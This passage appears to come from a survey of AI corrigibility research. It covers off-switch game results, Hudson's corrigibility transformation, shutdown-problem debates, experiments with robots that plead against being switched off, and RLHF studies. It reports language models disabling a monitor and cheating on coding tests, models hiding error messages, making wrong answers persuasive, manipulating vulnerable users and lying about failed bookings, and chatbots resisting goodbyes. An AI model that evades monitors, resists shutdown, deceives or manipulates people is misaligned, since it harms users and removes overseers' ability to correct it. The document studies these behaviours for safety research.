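| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for bypassing the human or switching itself off | 43 |
| Switch access | Loses by any change in the expected chance that the switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
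| Caution | Loses by any change in how well a list of other goals could be met, up to 1 | 21 |
| Task | The ordinary payoff, here between −10 and 10 | 1 |

The example weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions if each side effect counts either in full or not at all. Bypassing the human then loses 2 × 43 = 86 and can gain at most 85: 44 from truthfulness, 21 from caution and 20 from the task. A lie loses 44 and can gain at most 41. Under Theorem 1, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal robot in the single-round game waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and has no avoidable side effects. Among the policies that do all this, it picks the best one for the task.

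The argument for waiting doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs, so the result holds even if the robot is certain about the human's goals. It also holds when the human makes mistakes, so a self-driving car of this kind would wait for a toddler in the back seat to decide whether to switch it off.

### True statements that mislead

The truthfulness score lets the robot choose which true statements to make. Nayebi notes that a true message can omit crucial information. In the proof, the robot chooses the truthful message that does best on the task, given how the human will respond. Saying nothing also gets the full score, since silence contains no false sentence.

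In the running example, suppose the human is right 70 per cent of the time and the robot can send nothing, a full test report or a list of only the tests that the plan passed. With no message, waiting is worth 5. The full report is hard to follow, so it makes her right only 75 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth 5.5. The list makes her approve every time, which is worth 6, so the robot sends the list. Like the pressure to approve in the earlier example, the list can harm her if the action is much less likely to be good than the robot thinks. Soares and colleagues warned about this kind of search, in which the robot looks for the most useful message that the definition of truth permits.

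The caution score could prevent this if designers chose its list of other goals so that only one message had the least effect, though that message might well be silence. Designers could also include the human's understanding among those goals, but then they would have to measure that understanding.

Nayebi proves that the human benefits on average, but the proof assumes that she is vigilant. Carey and Everitt instead make the robot responsible for her vigilance. One of Nayebi's examples shows why the proof needs this assumption. An action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot waits, tells the truth and obeys, but she still gets −2 instead of the −1 she would have got by shutting it down.

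The guarantee also weakens when the robot learns the scores imperfectly. With the example weights, the bound on the chance of a violation is 7/3 of the combined error in learning and planning. Keeping that bound below 1 per cent requires a combined error under about 0.004, when the total payoff can reach 75.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but the conditions can all hold only if the robot discounts the future very steeply. At best, a payoff in the next round must count for less than about 9 per cent of the same payoff now. The paper puts the limit at up to one third, but that figure doesn't account for the fact that raising the weight on caution also requires raising every weight above it. For robots that discount the future less, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

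### Rewarding the robot as if it could refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a robot with almost any goal and changes the goal so that the robot accepts shutdown and other corrections. The method has three steps:

1. Give the robot a free way to refuse any correction. It then has no reason to take more costly steps to prevent one.
2. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the robot refused all corrections. Pay the robot this estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses or accepts.
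3. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The new reward for taking action a in state s is Q(s, a while refusing), plus δ if the robot accepts corrections. Here, Q is the total payoff the robot can expect under the original goal. The robot maximizes only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect later rewards.

In Hudson's example, a robot has to reach a target but must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 32 and loses 5 per cent of its value with each step. It is five steps away, or nine if the robot goes to the button first, and the tile triggers a request 90 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 8, and each route treated as one action, the payoffs are:

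| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuses shutdown | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct route, accepts shutdown | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Button first, refuses shutdown | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Button first, accepts shutdown | 20.2 | 28.2 |

The transformed robot takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also doesn't build an arm to press its button after an unlucky coin toss, because its reward is set by the payoff of a robot that refuses shutdown, which the arm can't improve.

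Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests a correction, the robot does as well on the original goal as before. The original goal must not place value on the robot keeping that goal. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the robot has. For robots that build other robots, Hudson adds a large penalty for creating any that are not corrigible, but this requires a list of the actions that create such robots.

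The method requires neither uncertainty about goals nor a robot that is trying to help the human, but it gives the robot no reason to keep her informed. The robot is indifferent between an honest report and a misleading one that takes no extra effort, and it prefers the misleading one if that also speeds up the task slightly. Hudson acknowledges that preventing corrections must put the robot at a disadvantage, at least a small one, and suggests including the duty to inform her in the original goal. This brings back the problem of writing that goal correctly. Training is another weak point, because the robot has to refuse some corrections early on to learn the value of refusing.

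In a simulated grid with a shutdown tile that worked 90 per cent of the time, transformed robots accepted shutdown in about 90 per cent of runs, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for robots trained in other ways. In a second grid, where robots picked fruit, a large reward for accepting corrections worked almost as well as the transformation.

Hudson also described the transformed goal in a prompt to three language models and gave them coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them. With the ordinary goal, the models disabled the monitor 73 per cent of the time when they knew how. With the transformed goal, they did so 1 per cent of the time, but still cheated in 92 per cent of cases. As Hudson intended, the transformation made them accept oversight without making their behaviour any better. The models only followed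 a description of the goal, so the test provides little evidence about whether training could reliably give them that goal.

### May a robot cause its own shutdown?

Soares and colleagues forbid the robot to cause its own shutdown because it might do harm to get itself shut down. Thornley (2024) keeps this rule in *The shutdown problem*. His robot must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

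Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown but keeps the ban on preventing it. If a robot's actions would lead to a catastrophe, he sees no reason to assume that it shouldn't encourage people to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and defend robots whose goal is to be shut down. Such a robot would press its own button if it could reach it, so one that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. They argue that the risk of the robot manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. That risk is greatest when the button is out of the robot's reach, as in the table of slanted reports, where a reward of 15 leads the robot to alarm her.

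Much of the disagreement depends on how the robot causes the shutdown. As in the earlier example, a robot that expects its plan to do harm can help the human by arguing for its own shutdown. A strict ban on causing shutdown would forbid even a truthful warning, while no ban would also permit false alarms and deliberate damage. Nayebi's rules are a compromise under which the robot may not switch itself off but may argue for shutdown if everything it says is true. This seems the most sensible of the three options, although the robot could still mislead the human by listing only the plan's faults.

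Thornley also proves a theorem that shows why it is hard to build a robot that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. Suppose a robot chooses consistently and has no preference about tampering with the button for its own sake. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between what would happen with a press and what would happen without one. Otherwise, it will try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one, and to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one.

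Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what a robot learns from a request. A clear request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and a robot that cares about people's wishes will be reluctant to ignore it. He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The reply relies on assumptions from the off-switch game, since the robot must be uncertain about the human's wishes or care about them. In Thorstad's version of the game, the human also makes her request before the robot chooses whether to tamper with the button, which leaves out the case where the robot talks to her first and makes sure she never makes the request.

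Thornley's own solution is a robot with no preference between futures of different lengths, so it won't give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown. This does not require uncertainty about goals either. Thorstad objects that it makes the robot less useful. To test the idea, researchers trained simulated robots to choose short and long games equally often and to collect as many coins as they could in each. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, such a robot averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary robot always chooses the long game and gets 100. Hudson adds that the approach can still fail to make a robot corrigible, because a robot with even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order plans as if it were certain to survive.

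## Evidence from people and from trained language models

Most of the cases so far assume that a robot can change a person's decision about its off switch. Psychologists have tested this assumption with real robots and switches. In related work, computer scientists have asked whether training a language model on people's approval teaches it to influence the people who approve.

### A robot that asks to stay on

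In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 89 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled what it said. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others.

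A voice over the loudspeakers then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot stayed silent. With the rest, it cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Technical problems ruled out four people, which left 85:

| | Left it on | Tried to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 (30%) | 30 (70%) |
| Robot stayed silent | 1 (2%) | 41 (98%) |

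The objection raised the share of people who left the robot on by 28 percentage points. With groups this small, the true effect could be from about 13 to 42 points. The robot's earlier manner, chatty or businesslike, made no significant difference to the decision.

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two hoped it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Some gave more than one reason. Almost none of these reasons concerned whether leaving the robot on was a good idea. In terms of the off-switch game, the plea changed the approval policy without giving people any information about U.

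Suppose a plea raised the human's approval by 28 percentage points whether the action was good or bad. In the running example, where the action is worth 6 on average, the robot would gain about 1.7 by pleading. If the odds were reversed, it would lose about 1.7. A robot that shares the human's payoff would therefore plead only for actions it expects to be good, but the plea would raise her approval just as much if the robot was wrong.

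The plea also slowed the people who did press the button. They waited 10.0 seconds on average if the robot had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. People waited longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a businesslike robot suddenly objected, perhaps because this clashed with their impression of it. People with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about as long whether or not the robot objected. A five-second delay was harmless here, but in the earlier example of the robot reaching for the wrong cup, the human had at most about three seconds to stop the hand.

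The experiment made it easy to refuse to switch the robot off, because nothing bad would happen if it stayed on and the loudspeaker message gave people no reason to switch it off. Participants also knew that cameras were recording them. Horstmann and colleagues suggest repeating the test in people's homes and with people who are not students.

### When someone tells people to press the switch

An older experiment instructed people to switch a robot off instead of giving them the option. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a robot with an expressive face. They knew they would have to switch it off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When they were told to do so, the robot begged to stay on. As they turned the dial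 to switch it off, its speech slowed to a stop.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, although they didn't have to. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. These averages come from groups of eight and eleven people whose times varied widely, and Bartneck and colleagues advise interpreting them very carefully. The robot begged in every group, so the study can't show how much of the delay was due to the begging.

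The instruction may explain why nobody refused, while 30 per cent of those who heard Nao's plea did. But the robots and tasks also differed, and the evidence for this explanation is unclear. When Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether the loudspeaker message had sounded like a request or a free choice, the average answer was almost exactly in the middle.

Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, added a reason for the shutdown. They asked 519 people online to imagine that the maker of their home robot wanted them to reset it because a defect might endanger the household. In the scenario, the robot pleads with its owner and appeals to their shared memories, which the reset would delete. The paper's figures imply that participants' average willingness to switch it off was about 8.3 on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 10 (absolutely certain).

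People who readily see minds in animals, machines and natural phenomena were less willing to switch the robot off, and people with a strong interest in how systems work were more willing, though both effects were small. More empathetic people expected to feel worse about switching it off but were no less willing to do it. Whether the robot was pictured with a human face, a metal one or something in between made no significant difference. The study had no group without a plea, and people may find it easier to ignore a plea on a page than one from a robot in front of them.

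Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, describe a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues in which people who liked robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. In Oberlender and Erel's own study, the robot made no request. Forty students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching, and then they switched it off. When all its motors cut out at once, as they normally would, most students described the arm as having died. When it first folded up slowly, most said it had gone to sleep.

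The arm moved only after participants pressed the button, so its movement couldn't affect that decision. But someone who feels she has killed a robot may hesitate the next time, which would be a reason for designers to make shutdown look undramatic. Oberlender and Erel did not test this.

### Approval as the goal

Nao's plea was scripted, but a language model could learn to influence people without a script if its training rewarded approval, as RLHF (training on human feedback) does. When the robot in the off-switch game changes the approval policy from π to π′, it gains E[(π′ − π)U], where U is the value of the action. A model that earns a reward for every approval gains E[π′ − π] instead, so the action's value no longer matters.

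The difference shows up in the running example, with the human who answers correctly 70 per cent of the time:

| What the robot does | How often she approves | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 62% | 5 |
| Informs her perfectly | 80% | 8 |
| Talks her into always approving | 100% | 6 |

The robot in the game would inform her, whereas the approval-seeker would pressure her to say yes every time, even if the odds were reversed.

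The language models in the experiments below are much closer to the approval-seeker. Nobody built them to be uncertain about a human's goal or to gain only when she does. Their behaviour can show that influence is possible and that ordinary training can reward it, but it does not test Theorem 1 or the results on assistance games, because those are about a robot with a different payoff.

Lang and colleagues worked out in theory what RLHF produces when people see only part of what a model does. Let J be the true average value of the model's policy, and J_obs the average value that the person would put on it from what she sees. The two differ by her mistakes:

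J_obs = J + (average overestimate) − (average underestimate)

With enough feedback, and if the same events always look the same to the human evaluator, RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs, the value the policy appears to her to have. If this policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, then J_obs must exceed the true value J by more than it does for the best policy, so she either overestimates more or underestimates less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. They prove (Theorem 4.5) that such a policy always shows at least one of the two.

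Both appear in the earlier example of an AI that can hide error messages while it installs software. The AI has already installed a driver, which is worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA. The total becomes 11 if the installation succeeds, −4 if it fails, and −5 if it fails and the AI hides the error message. The paper doesn't specify the penalty for hiding, which is set to 1 here. The user's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

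| Case | What the AI does | True value | Value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works half the time, suspicion 50% | Tries, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Tries, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Works one time in ten, suspicion 90% | Tries, shows errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| | Tries, hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, the AI learns to hide errors, as it would whenever the person's suspicion is below five in six. In the second case, the person is suspicious enough to make hiding errors unattractive, but this creates a different fault. The AI now attempts an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up.

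Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm a correct model of what the user believes. This fixed the second case, though they attribute that to luck. It didn't fix the first, because the user's ratings don't contain enough information to determine how much she minds the hiding.

### Wrong answers that persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect with real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

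For the stories, the researchers tried two automatic reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the judges also tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
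|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The trained story model defended wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read but passed the judges' tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set, whereas the program from before training had passed 58 per cent of it. The judges who assessed programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

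These results now look much weaker as evidence about normal RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. The story model therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Training also cut short some of the programming problems.

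Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges often lack information too, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

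The story experiment still shows, with real judges, that training can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive when it can't find the right ones. An honest model would say that it didn't know, but the task required it to pick an answer and defend it. A robot that has to recommend for or against its own shutdown without enough evidence would be in a similar position.

### Learning which users to mislead

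Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which is easier to exploit than feedback from paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that already had safety training and rewarded it for a thumbs-up from simulated users, played by other language models.

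| Type of conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users describe a harmful urge, as if to a therapist | Encourage it |
| Users want to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking worked, or talk them out of it |
| Users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Users ask about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

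In the therapy conversations, the researchers also tried a mix of users in which only 2 per cent would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while treating the rest properly. This behaviour is hard to catch by sampling, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36 per cent chance of including none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect it either, since the model scored the same as before training.

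Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model mostly switched methods. It stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalties for manipulation would fail in this way. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data.

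When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This text may not reflect what produced the answer, but an overseer who read it would have trouble telling the model from a well-meaning robot with mistaken beliefs about what helps people.

The researchers ran all of these experiments on simulated users they had designed to be exploitable, and they concede that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users respond similarly. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow changes in what people want, such as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

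### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, provide evidence from real products. Saying goodbye to one is a little like switching it off, because it ends the session. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes research on how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. Some beg the user to stay or demand to know where they are going. Others ignore the goodbye or write as if the user needed permission to go. Apps from five of the six companies studied used such tactics.

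The researchers sorted the tactics into six types. People stayed longer and exchanged more messages in conversations with each type than in conversations without manipulation. Some of the more aggressive replies also left people angry, guilty or uneasy, which could drive users away in the long run.

As with Nao, the appeals worked without giving people any useful information about whether to stay. But people who keep chatting have only delayed their goodbye, and may be staying to argue or out of curiosity. An app could have learned these replies from training that rewards long conversations, or a designer could have asked for them, and we can't tell which from the replies alone. In either case, the company benefits from longer sessions even when the user would rather leave.
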